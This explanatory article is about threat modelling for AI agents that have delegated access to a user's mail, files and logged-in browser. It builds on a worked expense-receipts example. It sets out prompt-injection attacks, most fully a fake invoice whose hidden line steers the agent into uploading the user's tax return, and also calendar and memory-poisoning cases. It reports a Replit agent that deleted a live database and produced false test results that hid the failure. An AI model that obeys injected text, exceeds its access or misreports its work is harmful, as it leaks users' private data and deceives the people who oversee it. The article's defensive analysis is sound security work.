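# Threat modelling for AI agents with access to a user's files, accounts and private data

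## What is an AI agent given when a user grants it access?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools to read or change things outside itself. For example, it might search a mailbox, read the results, open a message, save a file, and continue until the task is done. The number of available tools has grown quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

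An agent needs access to a person's files and accounts to do much for them, and people often grant it with one click that covers many later actions. Threat modelling means working out in advance what could go wrong with this access, who could cause it, and what they would need. It starts with a list of what the agent has received.

Most of the vocabulary is older than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defined a *principal* as the entity that receives authorisations and is therefore the unit of accountability. For an agent, the principals are the people, organisations and programs whose authority a request can use. A *grant* is a recorded permission that specifies who may do what, to which resource, on what conditions and until when. Its *scope* is the set of actions and resources it allows. *Rethinking Access Control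 for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses *approval* to mean an explicit yes from a user or reviewer that allows a sensitive operation or widens a grant. An approval is a *standing approval* if software stores it and allows later matching actions without asking again.

### One approval, thirty tool calls

One example is an assistant that files expense receipts. Every Friday it finds the week's receipts in its user's mailbox, saves them in the Documents folder and fills in the employer's online expense form. To set it up, the user let the assistant's software open Documents, connected the mail account on the mail provider's consent page, and let the software control a browser that was already logged in to the expense site. On the first Friday, a permission prompt for filing receipts appeared, and the user clicked "always allow".

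The model can act on the mailbox only through the software around it, usually called the host. In the sequence Surapani and colleagues describe, the host gives the model descriptions of the available tools, and the model outputs a structured request, or *tool call*, that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The host executes the call and returns the result as text, which can change the model's next request. The host can also contain an *enforcement point*, which is software outside the model that allows or blocks each call.

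On a Friday with seven likely-looking messages, five of them real receipts, the run might go like this:

| Calls | What the model chooses | What software executes | Access in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search words and dates | Host queries the mail server | Mail token |
| 2–8 | Which seven messages to open | Host fetches each message | Mail token |
| 9–13 | Which five attachments are receipts | Host downloads them | Mail token |
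| 14–18 | File names and locations | Host writes five files | Folder permission |
| 19 | The address of the expense form | Browser loads the page | Website login |
| 20–24 | Date, amount and category for each line | Browser fills in five lines | Website login |
| 25–29 | Which file belongs to which line | Host reads each file, browser uploads it | Folder permission and website login |
| 30 | That the form is ready | Browser presses "submit" | Website login |

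The user clicked before call 1, without specifying a message, file or amount. The model supplied all of those as it worked. By call 30, a single action involved four separate parties: the user wanted the claim filed, the model chose the action, the browser held the credential, and the employer's website received the request. Surapani and colleagues treat this separation as the root of the authorisation problem.

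Calls 25 to 29 each read a private file and send it to an outside organisation. Reading and sending are separate permissions. As Zhou and Zhang point out, permission to open a document need not include permission to transmit it. In this set-up, the folder permission lets the agent take the file out of Documents and the website login lets it put the file into the form, but no component checks whether that file should go to that organisation.

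### A folder, an account and a browser

On Unix and Windows, a program normally runs with the permissions of the person who started it, so it can open any file that person can open. Some operating systems also require the user's approval before a program can read a folder such as Documents, but that approval usually covers the whole folder. An agent given access to a folder so it can sort receipts can also read a tax return or passport scan stored there.

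Mail providers and most other online services grant access to accounts through a protocol called OAuth. Before OAuth, a person who wanted one service to use their account on another gave it the password. That service then had to store the password, could reach everything the password protected, and kept that access until the owner changed the password, which also cut off every other service that relied on it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the published standard, gives the example of a printing service that needs someone's photos from a photo-sharing site. With OAuth, the printing service gets the photos without ever seeing the password.

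What the service gets in place of the password is a token. Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, a revision still in draft, describe four roles, and the receipts assistant fills them neatly. The user is the resource owner. The assistant's host is the client. The mail provider runs both the authorization server, which issues tokens, and the resource server, which holds the mail. The exchange then takes seven steps:

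1. The host asks the authorization server for access to the mailbox.
2. The user logs in there and approves.
3. The host receives an authorization grant, a credential that stands for the user's approval.
4. The host presents that credential and asks for an access token.
5. The authorization server validates the credential and issues the token.
6. The host sends the access token to the mail server with each request.
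7. The mail server validates the token and returns the mail.

An *access token* is short-lived, which limits the damage if it leaks. One issued last Friday will normally have expired by this Friday, so the authorization server may also issue a *refresh token*. The client sends this longer-lived credential only to the authorization server, to obtain new access tokens of the same or narrower scope, and the user need not be present. Hardt and colleagues mention one possible policy under which a refresh token stays valid as long as the client uses it at least once every seven days. Under that policy, a job that runs every Friday would keep its access as long as no run was late. Logging out does not necessarily end the access either.

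OAuth tokens can limit what a client is allowed to do. A client that only needs to read mail can request a read-only scope, and the mail server will then reject its attempts to change anything. But OAuth defines no scopes of its own, so each service decides which ones to offer. A mail provider is unlikely to offer a scope that covers only messages containing receipts, so an assistant that needs only receipts can read all the mail.

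*AI Identity* (2026), a paper on standards for agents, finds that OAuth 2.0 assumes that a person consents at the time of access and that access passes in one hop from one client to one server. The assistant breaks the first assumption by working weeks after the user consents. It breaks the second by sending what it finds in the mail to the employer's expense site, a third party that had no part in the exchange between the host and the mail provider.

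Control of the browser is the easiest of the assistant's three kinds of access to set up and the hardest to limit. When a person logs in to a website, the site typically gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser attaches to each later request. An agent that drives the browser uses the same cookie, so the website receives much the same request as it would from the user's own click. No scope restricts the agent, so it can do whatever the logged-in user could do on the site. Unless the host restricts the agent to one address, this holds for every site where the browser is logged in, which for many people includes a bank and shops with a stored card.

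### Least privilege and ambient authority

The assistant has far more access than its task requires. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *least privilege*, which also dates from 1975, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (reprinted in *Principles*, a set of lecture slides by Levchenko, 2017). For the assistant, that would be access to the week's receipts, one subfolder and one form.

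Surplus access does no harm until a program uses it, and how easily that happens depends on whether the program has to choose the authority it uses. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines *ambient authority* as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares this to doors that have no keys and open automatically for anyone allowed through. Unix files work this way. A program names the file it wants without presenting a credential, and the system allows or denies the request based on who is running the program.

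All of the assistant's access is ambient from the model's side, meaning that the model writes a message number or file name and the host or browser supplies the token, folder permission or cookie. The request contains no record of whose purpose it serves.

### The confused deputy and prompt injection

The classic account of what follows is *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells "a nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) was stored in a directory named SYSX. It kept usage statistics in a file there, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX. Users could also name a file of their own to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file named BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the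 file for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write to files in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code, because the code that wrote the output was correct when written and became wrong only when the operators added the licence. The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and it could not specify which one it meant to use. This made it a *confused deputy*, a program led into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution was the *capability*, a single unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorises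 its use. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file. A user with no right to BILL would have no capability for it, and could not make the compiler write to it just by knowing its name.

Ordinary prose can mislead an agent. *Prompt injection* is text in a file, message or web page that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. Suppose a stranger emails the receipts assistant's user a plausible invoice, with a line in small grey type telling any assistant that reads it to attach the newest tax return to the claim or upload it to a web address. That line enters the model's working text at one of calls 2 to 8, alongside the user's instructions. If the model acts on it, the host reads the tax return and the browser sends it, and every access check passes. The read-only mail scope doesn't prevent this, because the file leaves through the browser. *Delegation Without Trust*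 (2026) summarises the problem: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Surapani and colleagues point out that an inbox is both something the agent needs permission to read and a source of adversarial instructions.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, is pessimistic about how far this problem can be fixed. SQL injection smuggles commands into a database query, and programmers can stop it by sending the command and the data separately. A language model has no such separation. According to the NCSC, training the model to favour real instructions, or marking which passages are data, tries to impose a distinction that the technology does not inherently make. It recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The Record quoted the paper's author as writing that the attacks "will remain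 a residual risk", and reported that the traditional repairs for confused deputies do not carry over to language models. That seems right about the confusion itself, but Hardy's idea can still limit the damage. If an assistant's host held a reference to one subfolder and to nothing else in Documents, the assistant could not upload the tax return, however thoroughly the email had misled it.

### Between the check and the use

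Access can also go wrong without hidden instructions, because what a program checks can change before the program acts on it. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw. For agents, the gap falls between one tool call and the next. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) reviewed 66 tasks from a test environment with simulated mail, banking, travel and chat accounts. They labelled by hand 56 tasks in which a later call relies on something an earlier call read having stayed the same. This count does not measure how often an attacker could exploit the gap. In their chat environment, the gap between the two calls averaged 1.7 seconds. Combining the calls into a single tool cut it to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer had to interpret the first result before the second call.

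Web pages are more likely than most things to change between when an agent reads them and when it acts. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes attacks in which the layout shifts so that a click lands on a different button, a price rises past the user's limit while the button stays in place, or a one-time code expires before the agent submits it. The receipts assistant is exposed between calls 29 and 30, when the total on the form could change after the model has read it and before the browser presses "submit". A review of the field, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports that researchers found this flaw to be common and exploitable across ten open-source browser agents and many real websites.

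The same reasoning applies to permission, over much longer gaps. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *complete mediation* (reprinted by Levchenko) requires a system to check authority at every access to every object, and they advised scepticism towards any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. An access token is one such remembered result. Hardt and colleagues explain that the authorization server can evaluate its policies once, when it issues the token, and the mail server then only has to validate the token. A standing approval is another. The assistant's user clicked to approve on the first Friday, and the assistant may act on that approval months later.

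### Why a phone-style prompt fits badly

Most people learned what a permission request looks like from their phones, and agent products have largely copied that design. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of permission. An app requests install-time permissions before it first runs, which assumes that someone already knows what it will need. It requests runtime permissions when it tries to use a particular resource, such as the phone's location. Both are workable on a phone because programmers largely fix an app's actions in advance. The app uses only a few resources, and the user can usually see the reason for a request on the screen when it appears.

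An agent chooses its actions as it works, based on text that mixes the user's instructions with whatever it has read so far. If a hotel emails a link instead of an attachment, the receipts assistant has to visit a website nobody mentioned at set-up. If a scan is illegible, the assistant could send it to an online text-recognition service, which would disclose the receipt to one more company. A list of permissions approved at installation would have to omit these actions or be so broad that it barely limited the assistant. Runtime prompts would catch them but interrupt the user up to thirty times every Friday, and Wu and colleagues expect that sort of load to cause fatigue.

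Individual prompts would not be easy to answer either. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent booking a domestic flight through a travel tool that instructs it to include the user's passport number, which the trip does not require. The tool might be malicious, compromised or just badly written. A box asking whether to share "traveller details" would look the same whether or not those details included an unnecessary passport number.

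They keep the install-time prompt only for connecting an account through OAuth. The user of the receipts assistant can sensibly decide once whether it may read the mailbox. But which messages it opens and where their contents go are not determined until the model makes each call.

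## What should a threat model of delegated access record?

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, uses four questions from the Threat Modeling Manifesto: what the system is, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the result is good enough. For delegated access, it helps to answer the first question in two steps, by listing what needs protecting and then drawing how data and authority move.

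The receipts assistant's assets include the mailbox, the Documents folder and the expense account. Credentials and stored permissions belong on the list too, because they give access to other things. Someone who steals the browser's cookies may be able to use the expense site without going through the assistant.

The drawing needs two kinds of arrow, one for who passed authority to whom and one for where content came from and where it can go. Surapani and colleagues keep these in two separate graphs. The assistant's authority passes from the user to the host. Content can start with anyone who sends the user an email, pass through the mailbox and the model's working text, and end up on any page the browser can open. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an AI industry body, describes a quick check known as the "lethal trifecta", which is whether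 an agent has private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three, like the receipts assistant, is much more likely to leak data.

Next, the analyst follows each arrow and works out who could misuse it. One of OWASP's worked examples is a workplace assistant with access to files, email and a calendar. An attacker's email leads it to search for sensitive information and send what it finds in a calendar invitation. People may not notice that calendar invitations can carry data out of the company until someone draws that arrow.

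The possible responses are to remove the access, narrow it, require confirmation, or accept the risk and record why. Giving the assistant a separate browser profile, logged in only to the expense site, would remove its access to the user's bank with little effort.

Finally, someone has to test the responses. Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. They granted a permission, withdrew it and repeated the task to see whether it failed. They also checked whether the menus showed the permission as withdrawn. OWASP describes threat modelling as an ongoing process, so the analyst should repeat it when the tools or instructions change.

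### A record for each grant

The analyst fills in one record per grant. The receipts assistant needs separate records for the mail account, the folder, the browser login and the standing approval, because each can end at a different time. No standard prescribes the contents, but several sources between them suggest nine fields:

| Field | Question it answers | What can go wrong if it is blank |
|---|---|---|
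| Requester | Who or what asked for the access? | A request that began in a stranger's email passes for the user's own |
| Principal | Whose authority does the agent use? | The agent uses one person's rights on behalf of another |
| Resource and operation | What can the agent reach, and what may it do there? | Permission to read a file becomes permission to send it |
| Purpose | Which task is the access for? | Access for receipts serves any later task |
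| Conditions | What must be true each time the agent uses it? | One approval covers a $40 claim and a $4,000 claim |
| Start | When did it begin, and with which tools and instructions? | Nobody notices that the agent has changed since the approval |
| Expiry | When does it end if nobody acts? | It lasts until someone remembers it |
| Ending events | What should end it sooner? | The user changes jobs and the assistant keeps filing |
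| Surviving work | What could continue after it ends? | The user cancels, but an upload or scheduled run goes ahead |

A threat model should record the requester and the principal in separate fields, even though they are often the same person. In the invoice attack, a stranger's text prompted the request, and the agent carried it out with the user's authority. A merged field would contain only the user's name, and the theft would look like an ordinary expense claim. Companies often cannot identify even the principal. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a responsible human across all their systems.

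Purpose is the hardest field for software to enforce. Surapani and colleagues observe that an OAuth scope such as "files.read" does not specify the task, the permitted recipients or the relevant set of documents. Purpose is still worth recording because a person reviewing the grant can see that its purpose has lapsed, even if no server can detect this.

The start field should record the agent's original set-up as well as the date, because the agent may have changed since the user approved it. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments. The provider of an existing tool might also change the tool's description, which can change what the model uses it for. Either change can expand what the agent can do without anyone installing new code. Surapani and colleagues recommend fresh approval or a revised scope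 in such cases, which is only practical if someone recorded the original set-up.

The expiry time and the events that end access need separate fields because an expiry time does not show whether a task is finished. Surapani and colleagues' reasons for revoking an agent's credentials include completing or cancelling the task, removing a tool, changing the model or its prompt, and detecting an injection. The user could not enter a date for any of these in advance.

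### The same fields in a published notation

Surapani and colleagues describe a single tool call with a seven-part notation, which they intend as a common vocabulary rather than a formal semantics. Most of the parts correspond to fields in the grant record. In their example, a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The agent passes the booking to a sub-agent (a second agent that handles part of the task), which is about to pay.

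| Part of the notation | Value in the example | Related grant fields |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of principals | User, operator, main agent, booking sub-agent | Requester, principal |
| Operation | Charge a credit card | Resource and operation |
| Target | The payment service | Resource and operation |
| Arguments | $847, the user's stored card, the airline | Conditions, which limit these values |
| Delegated scope | Flight booking for this user, at most $1,500, Tokyo, next Tuesday | Purpose, conditions |
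| Time and session | Session began three minutes ago, with no earlier payment | Start, expiry |
| Provenance | The user's request, the record of delegation, the search results | Requester |

The user in this example never mentioned $1,500, and Surapani and colleagues do not explain where the ceiling came from. In a real system this would matter, because if the model chose the number, a misleading web page might have influenced it.

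The notation records less about how access ends. Its time and session part can include whether someone has revoked the access, but it has no place for the events that should trigger revocation or for work that might continue afterwards, probably because it describes one call, while a grant may cover hundreds. Surapani and colleagues address the problem with a separate requirement that the authority to pay must end if the user cancels midway. They found no standardised mechanism for this in the literature they reviewed, and they list the revocation of sub-agents, cached data and pending calls as unresolved.

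They also describe an "authorization envelope", which is closer to a grant record. It is a structured document specifying the operations, objects and recipients a task allows, its time window, and how many times one agent may pass the authority on to another. A user who types "summarize and send the report" supplies almost none of this, so the model has to infer the rest.

### Who or what could cause the harm

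An outside attacker can exploit an agent's access without a password by putting text where the agent will read it. That text may take effect much later. Google's *Focus on Agents*, a map of the components of an agent and their risks, describes a calendar invitation with a hidden rule to open the user's front door when the user says an unrelated keyword. If an agent stores an attacker's text in its memory, the instruction can also remain after the original message is gone.

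A malicious tool has an advantage over an outside attacker because someone has already chosen to connect it. Its provider can misdescribe what it does, and its results can contain instructions. The Frontier Model Forum therefore treats a compromised tool as both a way to run hostile code and a source of prompt injection. An update can also make a trustworthy tool hostile. OWASP reports that an attacker put a destructive prompt into the code repository for Amazon's Q coding agent. Amazon unknowingly published it in a release that reached thousands of developers, but the prompt did not work as intended.

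Agents can also do damage when nobody is attacking them. Google gives the example of an agent that discloses private data by emailing the wrong "Mike". OWASP describes a more serious case, in which a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a real database and produced false test results that hid the failure. Limiting what an agent can reach helps against this kind of error, but filtering out hostile text does not. OWASP blames the Replit incident partly on poor separation between the test and live systems.

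A threat model should record the agent's provider, which is easy to overlook because it can expose private data even when every tool call works as intended. If the receipts assistant's model runs on the provider's servers, all seven messages it opens go there, including the two that are not receipts. An enforcement point that checks outgoing tool calls would not prevent this, because the model receives the messages before it proposes the next call. Google warns that application logs may store entire interactions and that companies may keep conversations for retraining.

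When people share an agent, one user can be a threat to another. Michael and Roesner give the example of a customer service agent, which must serve people with different goals without letting customers decide their own permissions. Attackers can also use shared memory. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker plants a false refund policy in memory that several agents use, and the other agents then apply it.

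Surapani and colleagues' list of adversaries also includes a compromised sub-agent, someone who intercepts or replays calls, and an insider who issues overly broad credentials, but it leaves out the provider. They assume that language models are unreliable rather than malicious, and conclude that a system should treat a model's output as a proposal for something else to check.

### What 21 research systems assume

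Michael and Roesner's survey shows which of these dangers researchers have designed for. It covers systems that let each user set their own permissions, rather than applying one policy to all of a product's users. A single policy might, for instance, allow passport details to go only to recognised airlines. That would be too strict for someone who uses a specialist travel service and too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport number.

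They collected the systems between April and early June 2026, starting from influential and recent papers and following citations outwards. Of the 30 candidates, they dropped nine that covered language models without tools, set policies only for a whole product, or described no concrete system. The remaining 21 were eight peer-reviewed publications, 12 preprints and one open-source system without a paper. They aimed for a representative set, not a complete one, so their counts indicate what researchers tend to assume but not how common each assumption is in commercial products.

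Fifteen of the 21 systems have a stated threat model. Ten of these guard against a non-malicious agent that misbehaves because of prompt injection or its own errors, six against third-party tools, two against outside data sources alone, and one against the agent's provider. Some systems are counted more than once. Twelve aim to protect the whole course of a task, while three aim only to stop private data from leaking.

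The figure of ten is less informative than it looks because it combines attacks with mistakes. A design that stops an agent from obeying a stranger's email may do nothing to stop it from misunderstanding its own user.

The papers behind the other six systems (DRIFT, VeriSafe Agent, ShieldAgent, PCAS, AgentSpec and GuardAgent) state no threat model. Their designers may still have considered threats. GuardAgent is the only system in the survey that addresses malicious users, and a later version of PCAS, which Michael and Roesner count separately as FORGE, does have a threat model. But without a stated threat model, a reader has to work out from the design what the system can withstand. AC4A, for example, relies on checks that third-party tools supply, which is reasonable only because its designers chose to trust the tools' providers. Its threat model makes that trust explicit, so a reader worried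 about malicious tools would know to look for a different system.

Michael and Roesner also identify attacker goals that these systems neglect, such as denial of service, covert advertising of the attacker's product, and using up the victim's money or paid model usage. Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it.

### What the general frameworks help an analyst find

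General frameworks can suggest threats that an analyst would otherwise miss. The oldest in common use is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to *Taking Maestro in Stride* by the security firm Bishop Fox. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege, and the analyst considers each threat for every part of the drawing. Bishop Fox argues that this method stops working for agents because an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once.

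STRIDE is also poorly suited to identifying access that should have ended. Suppose the receipts assistant files a claim with an employer its user left last month. The assistant has not impersonated anyone or gained a new privilege, because it used one it already had. An analyst could classify this as elevation of privilege, but would not think of it by going through the six categories.

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, introduced MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published the framework, which OWASP describes as an extension of STRIDE. It divides an agent system into seven layers, which IriusRisk, a vendor of threat-modelling software, lists as foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance,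 and the agent ecosystem. An analyst looks for threats within and between layers. This helps locate a weakness, but a grant's lifetime doesn't belong to any one layer. The assistant's host stores the standing approval, the mail provider controls the token, and a scheduler starts the next run. An analyst working through the layers one at a time could easily miss that the approval, the token and the scheduled runs all have to end.

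OWASP's guide is more specific, listing 17 threats and using six questions to lead the analyst to them, such as whether the agent relies on stored memory and whether it works with other agents. Two of its scenarios involve access that lasts too long. In one, an attacker persuades an agent to take on temporary administrator rights for troubleshooting, then exploits a misconfiguration to keep them. In the other, an attacker finds an agent's long-lived token in badly configured cloud storage and uses it until someone revokes or replaces it. The recommended defences include short-lived credentials, elevated permissions that expire automatically, and tool access that ends immediately after use. The guide also advises destroying a tool's isolated environment after each use, which would stop some leftover work. These measures cover expiry much more fully than STRIDE does, but the guide's recommendations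 do not cover a user who logs out or cancels a task.

OWASP (2025) released a shorter *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* the same month, with an entry on identity and privilege abuse. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises that entry as agents unintentionally reusing, escalating or leaking inherited credentials. Given this risk, an analyst should at least find out where each credential came from and whether the reason for issuing it still holds.

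Google's map has the fewest categories. It lists two risks, disclosure of sensitive data and "rogue actions", and three controls: user approval, limited permissions, and logs of what the agent does. Google recommends adapting an agent's privileges to the user's query, so that an agent filling in a form shares only what suits the context. The map includes attacks that lie dormant before activating, but it doesn't cover expiry, logout or revocation, so an analyst could follow all of it and still leave the last three fields of the grant record blank.

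The Frontier Model Forum discusses when an agent's access should end, but as an open research question. It suggests that agents might receive each permission only when a task requires it and lose it immediately afterwards, but warns that this would make them less useful for recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar every day. Similarly, if the receipts assistant lost its access after each run, the user would have to approve it again every Friday.

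## Whose request is it when an agent asks for access?

Several parties can shape an agent's request before it reaches a service, and the service may see only one of them. The user's name seems to belong in both the requester and principal fields of the receipts assistant's grant record, but to fill them in correctly, an analyst needs to know who passed authority to the agent, where its instructions came from, and which identity it presents.

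### Five layers of principals

Surapani and colleagues sort the principals behind a tool call into five layers. The receipts assistant fits all five if it also has a second agent that reads illegible scans:

| Layer | Principal | In the receipts example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human user | The employee who wants the claim filed |
| 1 | The operator, which configures the agent and supplies its tools and credentials | The company that sells the assistant |
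| 2 | The main agent, which plans the task | The assistant itself |
| 3 | Sub-agents, which take on parts of the task | The scan reader |
| 4 | Tool endpoints, which carry out the operations | The mail server, the Documents folder and the expense site |

Authority starts with the user, but the operator also has some. A user can request something the operator forbids, and an operator can connect tools that a given user has no right to use. The main agent counts as a principal because someone has to account for what it does, not because its decisions deserve trust. Sub-agents need their own layer because each can have separate instructions, memory and credentials, which the user may never see.

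The stranger who emails a fake invoice has no layer and no authority to pass on, yet can still influence what the agent does. The stranger therefore appears in Surapani and colleagues' provenance graph, which traces content, but not in their delegation graph, which traces authority.

### A valid credential and a stranger's instruction

Suppose the model acts on the hidden line in the fake invoice and proposes uploading the tax return. Every link in the delegation graph is valid. The user gave the host access to Documents and to a logged-in browser, and the host offered both to the model as tools. The browser's cookie is genuine, and the employer's site accepts attachments from this employee.

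The provenance graph, by contrast, shows that the instruction started with the stranger, arrived in the mailbox, entered the model's working text when the assistant opened the message, and ended up as a file name in the upload request. Surapani and colleagues describe this kind of prompt injection as untrusted content from layer 4 borrowing the authority of layer 0. They propose that the enforcement point check both graphs, one to find what authority is available and the other to decide whether the content behind the request may use it. The upload passes the first check but fails the second because the instruction came from the stranger.

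The second check is much harder to build. The dates and amounts on a legitimate claim also come from other people's emails, so a rule that blocked every call influenced by an email would stop the assistant from working. A usable rule must let an email supply the figure $42.10 but not determine which file leaves Documents. The host can record which messages the model had read before it proposed a call, but it cannot easily identify which one prompted it.

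Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to trace every consequential action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three. The tax return upload goes beyond what the user delegated. The user may also have trouble contesting it, because the expense site's log records it as an ordinary upload by the user.

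### Three ways to identify the agent

What that log could have shown depends on the identity the agent uses. There are three common designs:

| Design | What a log can show | What someone can withdraw separately |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the user's login | The user's name, whoever acted | Often nothing, without also logging the user out |
| The agent has its own account | The agent's name, but not who asked | The agent's access, for everyone it serves |
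| The agent's credential names both | The agent and the person it acted for | The agent's access, the person's access, or the link between them |

Letting an agent use the user's own login is the easiest option to set up, because the service doesn't have to change anything. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US government's standards agency, reports that giving agents personal and work credentials has quickly become common. According to the post, this destroys accountability, as does running an agent under the user's own account on a computer. Accountability matters most in areas such as payments and health records, where an organisation may need to prove who did something. Withdrawing the agent's access is also awkward. Some websites list each logged-in browser separately, so a user can end the agent's session alone if the agent has its own browser, but an agent that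 shares the user's browser also shares the user's session.

Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rules out borrowed logins in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). Thakker chooses between the other two designs by asking whether the agent does a job for the business or a task for one person. An agent that sorts support tickets does a job for the business, because it works across every customer's tickets and belongs to no single employee. It therefore runs under its own account, with permission to read the queue and change only routing and labels.

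This kind of account becomes risky when individual people can direct the agent. If the agent can read a salary file and one of its users cannot, that user may be able to get the figures by asking the agent, which is another example of the confused deputy problem. The log would show the agent reading a file it was allowed to read.

When an agent works on one person's behalf, Thakker recommends that it keep its own identity and that each request also carry that person's identity. The agent can then do only what both it and the person are allowed to do. For example, an engineer might be allowed to change any server, while the agent may only propose changes to test servers. When the agent works for that engineer, it is still limited to proposing changes to test servers. In Thakker's scheme, applying a change requires a separate permission and goes through the same review as a human's change would.

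The receipts assistant mixes these designs. Its mail token nearly identifies both parties, because the mail provider issued it to a particular piece of software with a particular user's approval. The user can disconnect that software without changing a password. But the token identifies only the product, not the individual agent or run. With the browser cookie, the assistant uses the user's own login. The user cannot fix that alone, because the expense site would have to offer agents a way to identify themselves. NIST acknowledges that consumer services are the harder case, since a company has little control over the agents its customers bring and may struggle to tell them from people. FIDO, an industry body for login standards, is in the early stages of looking at agent credentials tied to a user's identity.

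Careless engineering can also erase an identity that someone set up properly. Many companies use a proxy, a program that adds the credential to each request so that the agent never holds it. But if the proxy uses one shared credential for every agent, the agents all look identical in the logs, according to Help Net Security's interview.

None of these designs would have stopped the assistant from uploading the tax return. Even a credential naming both the assistant and the user would have described the upload accurately, since the assistant was working for that user. Better identification would help the user show the employer that software sent the file, and would let someone shut off the assistant without locking out the user.

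### Agent accounts in Windows

Microsoft (2025) describes an experimental Windows setting, off by default, that gives each agent its own account on a personal computer and a contained workspace with its own desktop. The agent works there while the user carries on in a separate session. Copilot Actions, a Microsoft feature that clicks and types in a user's apps, was among the first features to use this setting. The latest dated revision of Microsoft's support page is from December 5, 2025, when all of this was still in preview for volunteer testers, so the details below are a year old.

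Microsoft says it wants people to be able to distinguish an agent's actions from the user's. Giving the agent a separate account makes this possible, because Windows can attribute a changed file to that account. Microsoft also writes that Windows should be able to verify an agent's activity against a tamper-evident log, but it lists this as a principle rather than a finished feature.

The page's original advice for limiting agents' access to personal folders was to turn off the whole setting, which applies to every user of the device. Preview build 26100.7344 added a settings page for each agent, so the user can restrict one agent without affecting the others. There, the user can change the agent's folder permissions and choose which connectors (links to apps and system tools) it may use.

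The separation has limits. An agent account can still open any folder open to all logged-in users, and by default it can run any app installed for everyone. The separation also does not extend beyond the computer. If the user types their own password into the expense site from the agent's workspace, the employer's log will still contain only the user's name.

Giving the agent a second account on the machine also has some odd effects. A user who tries to shut down during an active Copilot Actions conversation may see a warning that someone else is still using the PC. On some company machines, management profiles created for agent accounts remained after the conversation or application had closed. Microsoft said it was working on a fix. An analyst who lists agent accounts among the assets should also check that they are removed on schedule.

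### Passing authority to a sub-agent

When the receipts assistant hands an illegible scan to its scan reader, it should pass on much less access than it has. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, drawing on a list of sharing requirements by Marc Stiegler, calls this attenuation, which means sharing only part of one's permissions. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) requires every step in a chain of delegation to narrow what the next agent can reach. The user can open everything in Documents, the assistant might need only the receipts subfolder, and the scan reader needs one image for perhaps a minute.

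OAuth handles such chains badly, according to Ibrahim and Li. In their example, a coding agent asks a ticketing agent to do something on a developer's behalf, which would take several tokens nested inside one another. Each token's contents are also fixed once the server issues it, so they cannot reflect later changes in circumstances. Ibrahim and Li instead treat a delegation as a contract whose terms software evaluates at each request. For example, a delegation might expire in ten seconds or be valid only on secure hardware. The software would check both the agent's own identity and the authority it inherited. Ibrahim and Li support the design with formal proofs and speed tests on large synthetic models. This is evidence that the design can work, but not that it can handle a real company's permissions. NIST points to a more incremental option called Transaction Tokens, a specification for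 carrying the details of an authorisation along a chain of calls so that the authorisation narrows as agents delegate.

A task can change as agents pass it along, even when their permissions are narrow. A user might ask for "this week's work receipts", the main agent might tell a sub-agent to "collect this week's invoices", and the sub-agent might then include a bill from a clinic without opening any file outside its scope. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) explains this with the "zone of indifference", a term from the study of human organisations for the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. The paper warns that a wide zone lets small misunderstandings spread down a long chain because no agent stops to question them. It proposes building agents that recognise an ambiguous request and either challenge it or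 ask a human. This depends on the model noticing the ambiguity, so it is useful alongside a narrow scope but a poor substitute for one.

### When two agents share a worker

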